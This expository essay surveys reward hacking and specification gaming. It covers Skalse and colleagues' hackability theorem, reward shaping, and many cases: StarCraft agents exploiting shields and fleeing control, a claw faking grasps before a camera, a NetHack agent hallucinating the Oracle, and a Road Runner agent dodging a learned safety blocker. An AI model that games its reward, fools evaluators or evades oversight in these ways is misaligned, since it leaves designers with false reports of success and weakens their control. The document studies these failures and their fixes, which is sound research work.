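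Long and Rinard give figures for genuine attempts at repair that were incorrect. They studied 69 of the 105 defects on which GenProg had been tried, excluding the other 36 because they judged them to be deliberate changes in functionality, not bugs. They ran SPR and a related system, Prophet, in 16 configurations, using over 9,000 hours of processor time. For 45 of the 69 defects, no candidate patch was correct in any configuration. Another 15 had at most one correct patch.

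For most of the programs, wrong patches that passed the tests typically outnumbered correct ones by hundreds to one, and sometimes by as much as a thousand to one. For PHP the ratio was only in the tens. Long and Rinard attribute this to PHP's test suite, which had about ten times as many tests as any other program's. That fits the first row of the table, although PHP differs from the other programs in more than its tests. These counts include all wrong patches, so they are not evidence of how common tampering was.

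### When a higher score can mean a worse result

In each of these cases, the checker ranks two outcomes one way and the designer ranks them the other way. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, turn this into a formal definition. Let J₁(π) be the expected total reward of policy π under one reward function and J₂(π) its expected total under another, with later rewards possibly counting for less. The two reward functions are *hackable*, relative to a set of policies Π, if Π contains two policies π and π′ such that

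J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

If J₁ is the proxy and J₂ is what the designer wants, switching from π to π′ raises the proxy score but makes the result worse. The pair J₁ and J₂ is *unhackable* if no switch between two policies in Π does this.

Both inequalities must be strict, and a deletion and a perfect repair both get full marks, so comparing them does not prove that GenProg's score was hackable. Comparing the deletion with the unrepaired program is more informative. With GenProg's weights, the unrepaired program scored 5, while a program that deletes the answers and prints nothing would get the full 15. Yet the unrepaired program is preferable because it does most of its job.

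Skalse and colleagues show how easily a reasonable proxy goes wrong, using the example of a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. If each clean room is worth 1, a proxy that counts only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, because raising it never lowers the true value. Dropping the bedroom from the proxy makes it hackable, because it then ranks a clean attic above a clean bedroom and kitchen. A proxy that counts all three rooms equally is unhackable if their true values are 1, 1.5 and 2. It becomes hackable if the kitchen is worth 3, because the proxy still ranks the attic and bedroom, together worth 2.5, above the kitchen alone.

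The paper's main theorem concerns the set of all *stationary* policies, which choose actions, possibly at random, based only on the current state. Over this set, a pair of reward functions is unhackable only if one of them is trivial, meaning that every policy gets the same expected total, or the two are equivalent, meaning that they rank all policies in the same order. (The abstract mentions only the trivial case.) A useful proxy that ranks policies even slightly differently from the true reward is therefore always hackable.

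The reason is easiest to see if an agent may also toss a weighted coin at the start to choose which of two policies to follow throughout. If a pair of rewards is unhackable and neither is trivial, some policy must be best under both. Otherwise, switching from the best policy under one reward to the best under the other would lower the first reward and raise the second, so the pair would be hackable. Some policy must also be worst under both, for the same reason. By adjusting the coin's weight, the agent can mix the best and worst policies to get any expected score in between.

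Suppose another policy does as well as a 70 percent chance of the best policy under the proxy, but only as well as a 30 percent chance under the true reward. A 50 percent chance of the best policy would then score lower than this policy on the proxy and higher on the true reward, so the pair of rewards would be hackable. The pair can avoid this only if each policy matches the same chance of the best policy under both rewards, which means the two rewards rank all policies identically.

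The proof for stationary policies is more technical, since they can't toss a coin once and remember the result, but the theorem still holds. It also holds when considering only policies that come close to the best possible proxy score, or only those that nearly always take the same action in a given state.

Suitable proxy rewards do exist when the set of policies is finite. Skalse and colleagues prove that, for any reward function and any finite set containing at least two policies that behave differently, some other reward is unhackable with respect to the first without being trivial or equivalent to it. The designer may still choose a hackable proxy. The cleaning robot had only eight policies, since it either cleaned each room or did not, and its attic-only proxy was hackable. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) compares only two policies, the best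 one under a learned reward and a reference policy. The learned reward and the true one are unhackable relative to those two, but may be hackable when a third is included.

Limiting an agent's behaviour can help because removing a policy from Π can never make an unhackable pair hackable, and it may remove the only comparison that made a pair hackable. Skalse and colleagues conclude that, in practice, designers who still optimise rewards must limit the possible policies or control the optimisation to prevent reward hacking.

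An agent that cannot delete files still has infinitely many policies if it can choose at random among its other actions, so the theorem still applies. Blocking deletion may therefore remove the worst shortcut without making the score safe to maximise.

### Why StarCraft agents let enemy shields grow back

The theorem allows one useful kind of change to a reward, which is a change that preserves the ranking of every policy. Designers often want to make such changes by adding shaping rewards for progress, because the reward they care about arrives too rarely for an agent to learn from.

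Reward shaping easily creates loops in which an agent keeps collecting reward without reaching the goal. Klassen's slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016) describe a 1998 experiment in which Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded a simulated bicycle for driving towards a goal, with no penalty for driving away. It rode in circles around its starting point. Klassen's simplified version subtracts 1 for every move and adds 3 for each move in the right direction. One move forward and one back then earn 2 − 1 = 1, so going back and forth forever earns more than reaching the goal.

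Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of shaping that avoids this. Choose a function φ, called a *potential*, that gives every state a number, and add the following reward whenever the agent moves from state s to state s′:

F = γφ(s′) − φ(s)

Here γ is the discount factor, which makes a reward one step later worth γ times as much. If γ is 1, the agent gains the difference in potential when it moves forward and loses it when it returns, so the shaping rewards around any loop add up to zero. In the bicycle example, the agent now loses an extra 3 when it moves back, so one move forward and one back earn 2 − 4 = −2, the same as without shaping.

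The result also holds for other values of γ. Over a whole attempt, each φ that F adds at one step cancels the φ that it subtracts at the next. If φ is zero at the end, only −φ(s₀) remains, where s₀ is the starting state. Every policy's total changes by this same amount, so the shaped and unshaped rewards are equivalent in Skalse and colleagues' sense. Ng and colleagues also proved that, for any added reward without F's form, there is some task in which it changes the best policy.

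*The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge* (Samvelyan, Rashid and colleagues, 2019) turned small battles from the strategy game StarCraft II into a test for teams of reinforcement-learning agents, each controlling one unit. The aim was to win as many battles as possible. Designers could choose to reward only the outcome, with +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, but by default agents earned reward for damaging and killing enemies, plus a bonus for winning. Some enemies were Protoss, a race whose units have shields that absorb damage and grow back if nobody hits them.

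Samvelyan told Dharna and colleagues that the agents learned to exploit the shields of Protoss units. Even when the agents could have killed a unit, they would repeatedly let its shield recover and then attack it again.

Suppose, for illustration, that an enemy has 50 points of shield and 100 of health, and that each point of damage earns one point of reward. For the potential, take φ = −(shield + health) and γ = 1, so that φ is −150 when the shield is full and −100 when it is gone. One cycle then earns:

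| Stage of the cycle | Reward for damage | Potential-based reward |
|---|---|---|
| Agents destroy the shield | +50 | −100 − (−150) = +50 |
| Shield grows back | 0 | −150 − (−100) = −50 |
| Total | +50 | 0 |

Each cycle ends in the same state it began in, but the damage reward gives the agents 50 points. Twenty cycles earn 1,000 points, while killing the enemy outright earns 150 for the damage, plus the bonuses. Those bonuses do little to discourage the cycle, since agents can repeat it and still win afterwards if they finish before time runs out. The potential-based reward still gives points for progress as soon as it happens but subtracts them when the shield recovers.

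If γ is 0.99 and each stage takes one step, the potential-based total is about +3 instead of 0. The cycle still isn't worthwhile, because the agent would earn exactly the same by standing still for two steps in front of a fully shielded enemy.

According to Parr's lecture slides *Shaping* (2024), "everybody changed how they do shaping" after Ng and colleagues' result, but the StarCraft benchmark, published 20 years after that result, shows that some researchers did not. Potential-based shaping also has a limit that follows directly from the theorem, which is that it preserves the best policies of the original reward, including any the designer would hate. If deleting a reference answer already earns a perfect score, deleting it is still an optimal policy after the shaping term F is added.

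### Predicting the shortcut

These arguments explain what an optimiser will favour once it has tried the alternatives, but they are much less useful for predicting what a particular training run will try. The probabilities in the search example determine the outcome, but in a real task nobody knows them beforehand, and in reinforcement learning they change as the agent learns.

Whether a system finds a real solution first also depends on how it generates and orders its candidates. In Long and Rinard's study, few of the patches that passed the tests were correct, yet Prophet often tried a correct one before the wrong ones. Its basic configuration included correct patches for 19 defects, and for 15 of these the first patch to pass was correct. Prophet had learned the features of successful human repairs and tried the most similar candidates first. But when Long and Rinard gave Prophet and a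 second system, SPR, a wider range of edits, which included correct patches for more defects, the systems often repaired fewer, because wrong patches passed first or testing took too long.

Skalse and colleagues similarly caution that their definition is "arguably too strict", because it treats a pair as hackable even if the only disagreement involves a policy that no search would find. For example, a dishwashing reward would be hackable if some policy solved climate change but left the dishes dirty, though a robot learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to find that policy. They also cite experiments by Pan and colleagues, who deliberately built flawed proxies for nine settings and found that optimising the proxy led to reward hacking in only five.

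The StarCraft agents illustrate the difficulty within a single game. Anyone who calculated the value of a cycle under the damage reward could have predicted the shield trick. But when researchers trained agents without shaping, the agents learned to leave the area where the learning algorithm controlled them, a shortcut that no calculation about shields would have predicted.

Everitt and colleagues' method has a similar limit. They draw a diagram in which arrows show the possible causes and effects in a task. If no path of arrows runs from the agent's actions through the reward function to the reward, the agent has no instrumental goal to tamper with that function. If there is such a path, the agent may or may not have that goal. The method can therefore rule out a shortcut, but it can't predict when an agent will take one that remains open.

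The proxy and the true reward may diverge only late in training. Skalse and colleagues cite experiments by Ibarz and colleagues and by Pan and colleagues in which the two rose together for some time, until the true reward suddenly collapsed while the proxy kept rising. Good results early in training are therefore weak evidence that the agent has no shortcut available.

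## Crashing, pausing or leaving the game instead of playing it

The StarCraft agents that let enemy shields grow back kept fighting. Other systems have scored better by pausing, crashing or leaving the game than by playing it, often because they could do that long before they could play well.

### Ending the contest

In 1997, students in Risto Miikkulainen's graduate AI class at the University of Texas at Austin wrote programs for a tic-tac-toe tournament. Players needed five in a row, and the board had no edges. Most of the programs searched ahead through possible moves, but one was a neural network produced by evolutionary search. Lehman and colleagues, who include Miikkulainen, describe how it won many of its games:

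1. The network read the board and produced the coordinates of its next move. To cover a wide range of coordinates, its output units used an exponential function, so a modest change inside the network could shift the chosen square by thousands or even millions of places.
2. It opened by choosing a square extremely far away.
3. Its opponents enlarged their stored copies of the board to include that square, ran out of memory and crashed.
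4. A program that crashed forfeited the match.

A 100,000 by 100,000 board has 10 billion squares. Storing each one in a byte would take 10 gigabytes, far more memory than a desktop computer had in 1997.

A forfeit counted as a win, just as five in a row did. Crashing the opponent took one move and no understanding of the game, while winning by ordinary play took at least five moves against an opponent trying to block them. Lehman and colleagues do not report a fix. The opponents could have avoided the crash by storing a list of occupied squares instead of the whole board, or the organisers could have limited how far a move could be from the pieces already in play.

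Pausing a game can work as well as crashing it. *The First Level of Super Mario Bros. is Easy with Lexicographic Orderings* (Murphy, 2013) describes a program that plays games for the Nintendo Entertainment System, a 1980s home console. The paper appeared at a humorous conference, but the program was real. It tried out many sequences of button presses on a simulated console, kept the most promising one, and repeated the process from there. It did not use evolution or reinforcement learning.

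Murphy's program worked out its own objective for each game from a short recording of Murphy playing. It looked for values in the console's 2,048 bytes of memory that tended to go up, such as the score or the level number, and then tried to make those values rise.

In Tetris, the player arranges falling blocks into complete lines, which then disappear. Placing a block earns a few points even if it lands badly, so the program piled up blocks as fast as it could and never completed a line. Just before the block that would have ended the game, it pressed Start to pause and left the game paused. The program could press Start because Murphy's recording included pressing it to get through the menus.

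The objective contained no penalty for losing, so the program must have compared only the memory values that followed each choice. Murphy gives no figures for Tetris, but losing would probably have lowered some of those values. Pausing would have preserved them and might have raised a few. In another game, Bubble Bobble, Murphy suspects that a pause looked like modest progress because values such as the position in the music kept advancing.

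Murphy did not patch the program and was reluctant to take the Start button away, because pausing had been useful in Bubble Bobble. When its character was in danger in that game, the program paused for about a thousand frames, or 17 seconds, and used up its bad candidate sequences until it found a good one. It then resumed and killed three monsters. Murphy suggested letting the program skip a turn instead, so that it could discard bad candidates without pausing. That might have replaced the pauses in Bubble Bobble, but it would not have helped in Tetris once every way of continuing lost the game.

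An agent may even score higher by dying. In the Atari game Road Runner, the player controls a bird pursued by a coyote and earns points for eating birdseed and knocking the coyote out. Citing earlier work by Bellemare and colleagues, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) describe in *Trial without Error* how reinforcement-learning agents learned to die at a precise moment on Level 1, which made them repeat part of that level. They scored more points there than on Level 2, which takes a long time to master.

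Suppose that repeating part of Level 1 earns 2,000 points, a clumsy attempt at Level 2 earns 500, and a skilled one earns 5,000. An agent that stops dying on Level 1 and moves on to Level 2 at first earns 1,500 fewer points each time. It has to make many poor attempts before Level 2 becomes the better choice, but training discourages those attempts. Saunders and colleagues remark that a human player would never get stuck this way.

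The researchers tried to remove the trick by preventing every death on Level 1. For the first 4.5 hours of training, a researcher watched the agent and overrode any move that was about to get it killed. They then trained an image-recognition network, the *blocker*, to imitate these decisions and replace the researcher. The agent rarely died until about 16 million frames into training, when it found another way to do so. It ran along the very top of the screen to the right-hand corner and waited for the coyote. The blocker had presumably seen too few examples of that position to classify it as dangerous.

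The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the blocker's 20,000 training frames and retrained it. The death rate fell from one per 500 frames to one per 10,000, compared with one per 200 for an agent with no supervision. They also tested an agent that was penalized for dying but had no blocker after the human stopped watching. It continued to die at a low rate, even though the penalty was larger than anything it could earn in a game.

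Lehman and colleagues describe a similar trick in Q\*bert, an Atari game in which the player hops between platforms. A team at the University of Freiburg used an evolutionary algorithm to produce an agent that lured an enemy into jumping off the platforms with it. The agent earned points for killing the enemy, and because of a bug the game did not count the agent's own death, so it could repeat this until the game reached its limit of 100,000 frames.

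### How patches led to new exploits in hide-and-seek

A simulator gives an agent more to exploit because the designers have to program the laws of physics as well as the rules of the game. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) used reinforcement learning to train a team of one to three hiders against a team of one to three seekers in a simulated arena with boxes, ramps and walls. Agents could grab objects and lock them in place, and only the team that had locked an object could unlock it.

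Each game lasted 240 steps. The seekers could not move for the first 96, and nobody earned anything during that time. At each step after that, the hiders received +1 if they were all out of sight and −1 if a seeker could see any of them, while the seekers received the opposite. A team of hiders could earn at most 144 points, and the score did not depend on how they stayed hidden.

In the early versions without edges, hiders could earn all of these points without building anything by running away behind a piece of wall. Dharna and colleagues write that these hiders always won. According to a summary by the technology publisher Packt, OpenAI described the object as a box in its list of surprising behaviours and said that hiders rarely learned the trick. Both accounts may be right about the frequency, since hiders could rarely learn the trick but always win once they had.

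The designers added outer walls and a penalty of −10 for going too far outside an 18-metre square. If the penalty applied at every step, as the reward for hiding did, a hider outside the square lost ten points for each point it could gain. Baker and colleagues included exterior walls in only some games, so in the others the penalty was probably the only thing that kept the agents in. Dharna and colleagues guess instead that the penalty was a backup in case agents got past the walls.

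After this patch, the teams developed the kind of strategies the designers had hoped for, and each new strategy gave the other team a reason to counter it. The episode counts below come from Baker and colleagues, except the last, which comes from Quanta Magazine's *Playing Hide-and-Seek, Machines Invent New Tools*.

| Strategy | Games played before it appeared | What countered it |
|---|---|---|
| Hiders build forts from boxes and walls | 25 million | Seekers climb in with ramps |
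| Seekers use ramps to enter forts | 100 million | Hiders lock the ramps far away |
| Hiders lock ramps at the edge of the arena | 110 million | Seekers surf on boxes |
| Seekers surf on boxes | 380 million | Hiders lock the boxes too |
| Hiders lock all the boxes before building | 458 million | No further strategy appeared |

Baker and colleagues had expected the locked ramps to be the end of the sequence. But a locked ramp can still be climbed, and the seekers found another use for it:

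1. A seeker dragged a box to the locked ramp, climbed the ramp and jumped onto the box.
2. It grabbed the box underneath it, which bound the two together.
3. It applied the force that normally moved it along the ground, and the box moved with it.
4. It rode the box to the hiders' fort and jumped in.

A person standing on a box could not move the box this way without pushing against something else, but the simulator let agents apply a force to themselves even when they were not touching the ground. Once the seeker could see a hider, the seekers received +1 at each step instead of −1.

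The hiders responded to box surfing without the designers having to patch it, but this response was only partly effective. Small teams often had too little time to lock every box, and the hiders' reward kept falling even after they had learned to try locking them all.

The hiders also learned to get rid of ramps by pushing them into a corner of the arena at the right angle, so that they passed through the wall and out of the seekers' reach. Quanta Magazine describes the simulator as preventing impossibilities such as agents walking through walls, but it evidently did not always stop ramps from passing through them. Seekers discovered how to launch themselves upward by running at a wall with a ramp at the right angle.

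Physics simulators commonly allow this kind of fault because they move objects in small steps and check for collisions after each one. If two objects overlap at a check, the simulator pushes them apart, and it may push too hard or in the wrong direction. Lehman and colleagues describe evolved soft robots that sank slightly into the ground between checks and used the resulting upward push to move by vibrating. Their designers made the simulator check more often, increased the damping on contact with the ground, and set a minimum body size.

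The earlier patch may have made it more worthwhile for hiders to push ramps out of the arena. On endless ground, a seeker could have fetched a ramp from wherever the hiders had left it. With a boundary and a penalty for crossing it, hiders could leave ramps outside and seekers had a reason not to go after them. In a simpler version of the arena, Baker and colleagues also penalised agents for taking objects outside. They do not say whether they added this rule because of the ramps, but it would have removed the benefit of pushing them out.

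Even with the boundary, when the researchers removed the walls and reduced other variation between games, some hiders again learned to run away using boxes as moving shields. The teams also developed only two stages of strategy instead of six. The more varied arenas probably helped because a trick that worked in one layout often failed in the next.

### StarCraft agents that let the game play for them

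In StarCraft, agents learned to run out of the area where the researchers' training software controlled them, after which the game's built-in AI took over their units and fought the battle. Samvelyan and colleagues had set the enemy, which the built-in AI also controlled, to "very difficult". Jakob Foerster, one of the researchers, told Dharna and colleagues that rewards rose during the first experiments without reward shaping, so training seemed to be going well. The researchers discovered what the agents were doing when they watched the battles.

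With a reward of +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, a team that wins with probability p has an expected reward of 2p − 1. Suppose that untrained agents win 5 percent of their battles and the built-in AI would win half of them. Staying then earns −0.9 on average, and leaving earns 0. Leaving remains the better choice until the agents can outplay the built-in AI, but agents that leave immediately get no practice to help them improve.

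Samvelyan and colleagues changed the boundary so that the built-in AI no longer intervened. After that, agents could raise their reward only by winning battles themselves.

### Doom without fireballs

In *World Models*, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) trained an agent in a simulator that was itself a neural network. The task came from the shooting game Doom. Monsters on the far side of a room throw fireballs at the player, and the score is the number of time steps the player survives, up to 2,100 (about a minute). The researchers recorded 10,000 games of random play and used them to train a *world model*, which predicted what would happen next and whether the player would die. They then used evolutionary search to tune a small controller entirely inside the model.

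In early experiments, the controller found ways of moving that stopped the monsters from firing at all in some games, and ways of making fireballs vanish as they began to form. Neither trick works in Doom. The model had learned from random play, so its predictions were unreliable for movements that random play rarely produces. The search for controllers that survived a long time favoured movements for which the model wrongly predicted no fireballs. These errors were easier to exploit because the controller also received the model's internal state as an input, much as if a player could read the game's memory.

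The patch was to make the model less predictable. At each step the model estimates the probabilities of several possible next states and picks one at random, and a setting called the *temperature* controls how much chance affects the choice. Ha and Schmidhuber trained controllers at five temperatures and tested each one in the real game. The table gives the average number of steps survived:

| Temperature | Inside the model | In the real game |
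|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |
| Random play | – | 210 |

At a temperature of 0.10, the monsters in the model never fired, whatever the controller did. The controller therefore got a near-perfect score without using a trick or learning to dodge fireballs, and in the real game it survived no longer than random play. At 1.15, the model was harder than the real game, and the controller trained in it survived well past the 750 real-game steps that counted as solving the task, although its results varied widely from game to game. Higher temperatures, which add more randomness, made the model too difficult to learn from.

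Scores inside the model would have been a terrible guide for choosing the temperature, because the worst controllers scored highest there. Ha and Schmidhuber could find a good setting because they could test controllers in the real game. For harder tasks, they propose a cycle in which the controller plays the real game, the model learns from the new recordings, and the controller trains in the improved model. This should correct many of the errors that a controller exploits, because the recordings would contain what really happens when it tries to exploit them.

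### Exploit or invention

Baker and colleagues seem to have had mixed feelings about box surfing. Baker told Quanta Magazine that the team had not expected it to happen but that "it was exciting when it did." Their paper presents surfing as one of six stages of increasingly complex strategy, but its closing discussion lists it with the runaway hiders among the "unwanted behaviors" that future environments should avoid.

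Researchers disagree about other cases too. Lehman and colleagues' chapter on "legitimate solutions" that exceeded expectations includes the six-legged robot that walked upside down. Dharna and colleagues call the same behaviour an exploit, although Lehman and Clune helped write both collections.

A strategy can be welcome even if it exploits a bug or stops the opponent from playing. Murphy's program used a bug that lets Mario defeat an enemy above him if he is moving downward when they touch, because the game counts this as stomping on it. Murphy was delighted and listed bug exploitation among the program's achievements. In a variant of hide-and-seek, Baker and colleagues rewarded seekers for collecting food and penalised hiders by the same amount. They expected the hiders to build a large fort around the food. Instead, the hiders pushed the seekers into a corner while the seekers were still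 unable to move, and walled them in with boxes. The researchers called this "extremely efficient and effective", although it kept the other side from competing, as the tic-tac-toe crash did.

Dharna and colleagues suggest that the hide-and-seek designers wanted agents to use strategies like those a human might try, and not to exploit flaws in the game's physics. But requiring agents to play like humans would be a poor general standard, because it would also rule out AlphaGo's surprising move against Lee Sedol.

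A more useful test is to repair the suspected fault and see whether the strategy still works. The tic-tac-toe network's opening move would be nearly worthless against an opponent that stored only the occupied squares. Box surfing would stop if agents had to touch the ground to push themselves along, and the Doom controller's trick failed as soon as it faced real fireballs. The corner trap would still work under more accurate physics, since it needs only boxes and opponents that cannot move. Forbidding it would change the rules of the game rather than correct an error in the simulation.

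This test can also cast doubt on solutions that researchers admired. Lehman and colleagues describe digital organisms that had to follow a trail of nutrients and lost points for stepping off it. Their sensors could not detect the end of the trail, so the researchers expected even the best organism to take one step too many. One evolved a way to count its steps and stopped at the end. Lehman and colleagues present this as an elegant solution, but an organism that stops after a fixed number of steps would fail on a trail of a different length. That matters only if the researchers wanted it to follow trails in general.

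When the bug is part of the real task, the answer also depends on the purpose. The Freiburg team's agent found a second bug in Q\*bert. After the agent completed the first level in a particular way, the game did not advance, the platforms began to blink, and the agent rapidly gained points. This raised the best reported score from about 24,000 to nearly a million. Fixing the bug would remove the advantage, but the bug is part of the game that people play. The score is a genuine record if the goal is only to earn points, though it is weak evidence of how well the agent can play the later levels. The discovery was also useful as software testing, since even the developers of a different version of the game had not known about the bug.

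Removing an exploit can also remove useful behavior that agents learn in response to it. The hiders learned to lock every box before they built a fort, and larger teams divided the work. Two hiders locked 25 percent more boxes than one, and three locked 36 percent more. They learned this cooperation only because the seekers had started surfing on boxes, although the cooperation itself did not rely on a fault in the physics.

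## Making the success detector report something false

In some cases, the event meant to earn the reward never happens, and the agent changes only the reading that the checker relies on, such as a camera image, a voltage or a symbol on a game's screen. Everitt and colleagues described this as input tampering. By contrast, a hide-and-seek seeker that surfed to a fort on a box did end up seeing the hiders.

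A success detector that is accurate in ordinary play can become unreliable once an agent is trained on it. For example, if a detector reports 101 successes in 10,000 ordinary games and 100 of them are real, about 99 percent of its reported successes are correct. But training favours whichever kind of success is easier to produce. If false successes are easier, nearly all the successes reported by the same detector may soon be false.

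### A claw in front of the camera

In 2017, OpenAI researchers tried to train agents without writing a reward function. Dharna and colleagues quote their account. A person occasionally compared two video clips of the agent's behaviour and chose the one that came closer to the goal. The system inferred a reward function from these choices and trained the agent on it. In one task, a robot's claw had to grasp objects.

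The person saw the scene from only one angle. The agent learned to put the claw between the camera and the object, so that it seemed to be holding the object, and did not learn the fine movements that a real grasp requires. A single image shows the claw's height and left-right position fairly well, but it may show very little about its distance from the camera. The claw could therefore look right on the screen just by lining up with the object, whereas a real grasp requires it to be in the right place in all three directions and then close its fingers.

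Systems that learn from comparisons commonly assume that a person will prefer clip 1 to clip 2 with probability

P = e^(r₁) / (e^(r₁) + e^(r₂))

where r₁ and r₂ are the rewards that the system assigns to the two clips. If people cannot tell a real grasp from an apparent one, they will choose each about half the time, and P is one half only when r₁ and r₂ are equal. The system will therefore learn to reward both equally. Collecting more comparisons from the same camera would only confirm this.

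The researchers added visual cues that helped people judge depth, so people had a reason to prefer the real grasp. Dharna and colleagues do not record how the team noticed the fault or how well the robot grasped objects afterwards. OpenAI's researchers claimed only to have addressed "this particular problem", and warned that the method depends on the evaluators' sense of what correct behaviour looks like. For instance, depth cues would not help anyone judge whether a grip was firm.

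The researchers also wrote that some policies "trick the evaluators". But the agent could learn to cover the object without knowing that anyone was watching, as long as covering it earned as much reward as holding it.

### A radio in place of an oscillator

The claw's judges lacked information about depth. In an experiment that Bird and Layzell reported in 2002, the checker lacked information about time.

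The researchers used evolutionary search to design an oscillator, a circuit that turns a constant power supply into a regular wave. The target was 25,000 cycles per second. Each candidate was a set of connections on a board of programmable switches with plug-in transistors, so they could measure how a real circuit behaved instead of simulating it. They left out capacitors, the components that usually set an oscillator's rhythm, to see whether evolution would exploit some less obvious property of the hardware.

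According to Dharna and colleagues, the fitness function rewarded a circuit for producing any measurable signal, matching the target frequency and keeping that frequency steady. The reward for any signal meant the search could start from circuits that produced only noise, since they would still score something and might improve.

One circuit earned a nearly perfect score. But when the researchers examined its output with an oscilloscope, which displays how a voltage changes over time, they saw the frequency fluctuating rapidly. The metal tracks on the board were acting as an antenna, and the circuit was amplifying radio waves from nearby computers instead of generating its own wave.

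The checker sampled each signal for only two milliseconds, which is 50 cycles at 25,000 cycles per second. A signal that happened to hold steady for those 50 cycles scored as well as one that would have held steady indefinitely.

Dharna and colleagues record no fix. A longer sample would have exposed this circuit, but a circuit that received a steady broadcast would still have passed, because the fitness function did not depend on where the wave came from. Shielding the board from radio waves would have ruled out both circuits. So would simulating the board, since a simulation would contain no neighbouring computers, but the researchers were studying what evolution could do with real hardware. They had removed the capacitors to encourage unusual solutions, and evolution did produce one, though it was a radio rather than an oscillator.

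### Hallucinating the Oracle

NetHack is a 1987 game that generates a new dungeon each time it is played. Researchers train agents on it through the NetHack Learning Environment, which includes a task of finding the Oracle, a character who lives several levels down. The agent receives a reward of 50 for reaching the Oracle and nothing for progress along the way. Before 2023, no one had reported meaningful progress on this task without using recordings of human play.

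In *Motif*, Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues (2023) added a second reward based on a language model's judgement. NetHack often displays short messages, such as "The door opens." The researchers gave the language model Llama 2 pairs of these messages and asked which was the better sign of progress. They then used the comparison formula above to fit a reward function to 500,000 pairs. A separate agent chose all the moves and learned to play by reinforcement learning, with this reward added to the one for finding the Oracle.

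The agent completed the task in about 30 percent of games according to Klissarov and colleagues, or 40 percent according to Dharna and colleagues. When the researchers looked at how it played, they found that it almost never left the first level. It had learned to do the following:

1. It stayed alive, sometimes for thousands of turns, until it met a yellow mold, a monster whose body contains a hallucinogen.
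2. It killed the mold and ate the corpse, which made its character hallucinate.
3. It found another monster and did not attack it, even though the monster might attack first. During a hallucination, the game displays each monster as a randomly chosen creature and keeps changing the choice.
4. If the agent survived and the hallucination lasted long enough, the monster eventually looked like the Oracle, and the environment declared the task complete.

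The detector checked whether a character near the agent looked like the Oracle, but not whether it really was the Oracle or whether the agent was hallucinating.

In the third step, the agent had to avoid killing the monster because each turn beside it was another chance to succeed. Suppose, for illustration, that the game chooses among 400 appearances at random every turn. A monster that stays nearby for 100 turns then has a 1 − (399/400)¹⁰⁰ chance, about 22 percent, of looking like the Oracle at least once.

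An agent trained only on the reward for finding the Oracle did not discover this exploit. It would have had to complete the whole sequence by chance before receiving any reward. The reward for messages probably helped with the early steps, because the messages with the highest rewards included several about killing monsters and two that offered the player a corpse to eat. According to Dharna and colleagues, the researchers suspected more generally that the added reward made the agent explore more deeply and encounter rarer parts of the game.

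Klissarov and colleagues use the term *misalignment by composition* for cases where two rewards each lead to acceptable behaviour alone but to unwanted behaviour together. The term describes what they observed, but it could mislead readers about where the fault lay. The task's own detector, not the reward for messages, made a hallucinated Oracle count, and it had the same flaw when agents trained on the task reward alone. The task reward had seemed harmless because those agents hardly ever earned it.

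A task with no known exploits may therefore have undiscovered ones. The environment had been public since 2020, but the lack of reported exploits over those years was weak evidence that the detector worked, because agents were not completing the task in any way. It would be stronger evidence if agents often succeeded and someone checked how they did it. Lehman and colleagues warn that hindsight makes surprising results look more predictable than they were, which may be why the missing check for hallucination seems obvious now.

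Klissarov and colleagues created a version of the task called *oracle-sober*, in which success counts only if the agent is not hallucinating. Their agent could still complete it, though less often, so the same method could earn the reward by finding the real Oracle. The new condition blocks the one known cause of a false Oracle. Checking the game's internal record of what the character is would also guard against causes that nobody has found yet.

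Another change removed the behaviour without touching the detector. The researchers reworded their instructions to Llama 2 while keeping nearly the same meaning. The new version, for example, asked the model to comment on its uncertainty and said "message" instead of "description". An agent trained with the resulting reward learned to go down through the dungeon and look for the real Oracle. The fix was not reliable, since nothing in the new wording concerned hallucination and the exploit still earned the full reward. But it shows that other influences on training can strongly affect what an agent learns from a flawed detector.

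### Crafting tables that did not exist

A second example comes from the building game Minecraft. In *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022) wanted an agent to obtain a diamond pickaxe within ten minutes of starting a new game. The agent used a simulated mouse and keyboard and had to collect or make a long series of items first. Players cut logs, turn them into planks and use the planks to make a crafting table. They need the table to make a wooden pickaxe, which lets them mine stone for a better pickaxe, and so on through iron to diamond.

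An agent that started with random actions almost never made progress, so the researchers first trained a *foundation model*, a general-purpose starting point, to imitate the players in about 70,000 hours of online video. They then trained it further with reinforcement learning, rewarding it for each item it obtained.

Dharna and colleagues, including Jeff Clune from the Minecraft project, describe how the agent obtained items without making them. It clicked on an item in the game's recipe book and closed the inventory before the game had filled in the ingredients. The item then appeared in the inventory, although the agent had consumed no materials and could not use it. The reward function detected the item and gave the full reward.

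The game did not count this as crafting, so a reward function that required a crafting event for each crafted item would have rejected the false ones. Dharna and colleagues do not report such a fix or say how the researchers discovered the problem.

False crafting was a poor strategy for an agent that could play well. In Baker and colleagues' published reward scheme, a crafting table was worth 1 point, while all the rewarded items up to the first three diamonds and the first diamond pickaxe were worth a total of 40. Without a working table, an agent could normally earn only the 4 points for logs, planks, sticks and the table itself. But an agent that had not yet learned to use a table lost no reward by making a false one, and it then got no practice with a real one.

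The agent that avoided this trap started from the *early-game model*, a version of the foundation model further trained on videos whose descriptions contained phrases such as "new world" and "let's play episode 1". These videos mostly show the first minutes of a game. After reinforcement learning, the agent made an iron pickaxe in over 80 percent of games, collected diamonds in almost 20 percent and made a diamond pickaxe in 2.5 percent, none of which is possible with false tools.

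Dharna and colleagues report the researchers' hypothesis that the extra training had made the agent more likely to gather materials and craft items properly. The crafting rates fit this. Before any reinforcement learning, the foundation model made an average of 0.19 crafting tables in an hour of play, compared with 5.44 for skilled human players. Training on the extra videos raised the model's rate by a factor of about 2.5. That would have made it more likely to find the real solution early, and once it could use a table to make a pickaxe, a real table was worth far more than a false one.

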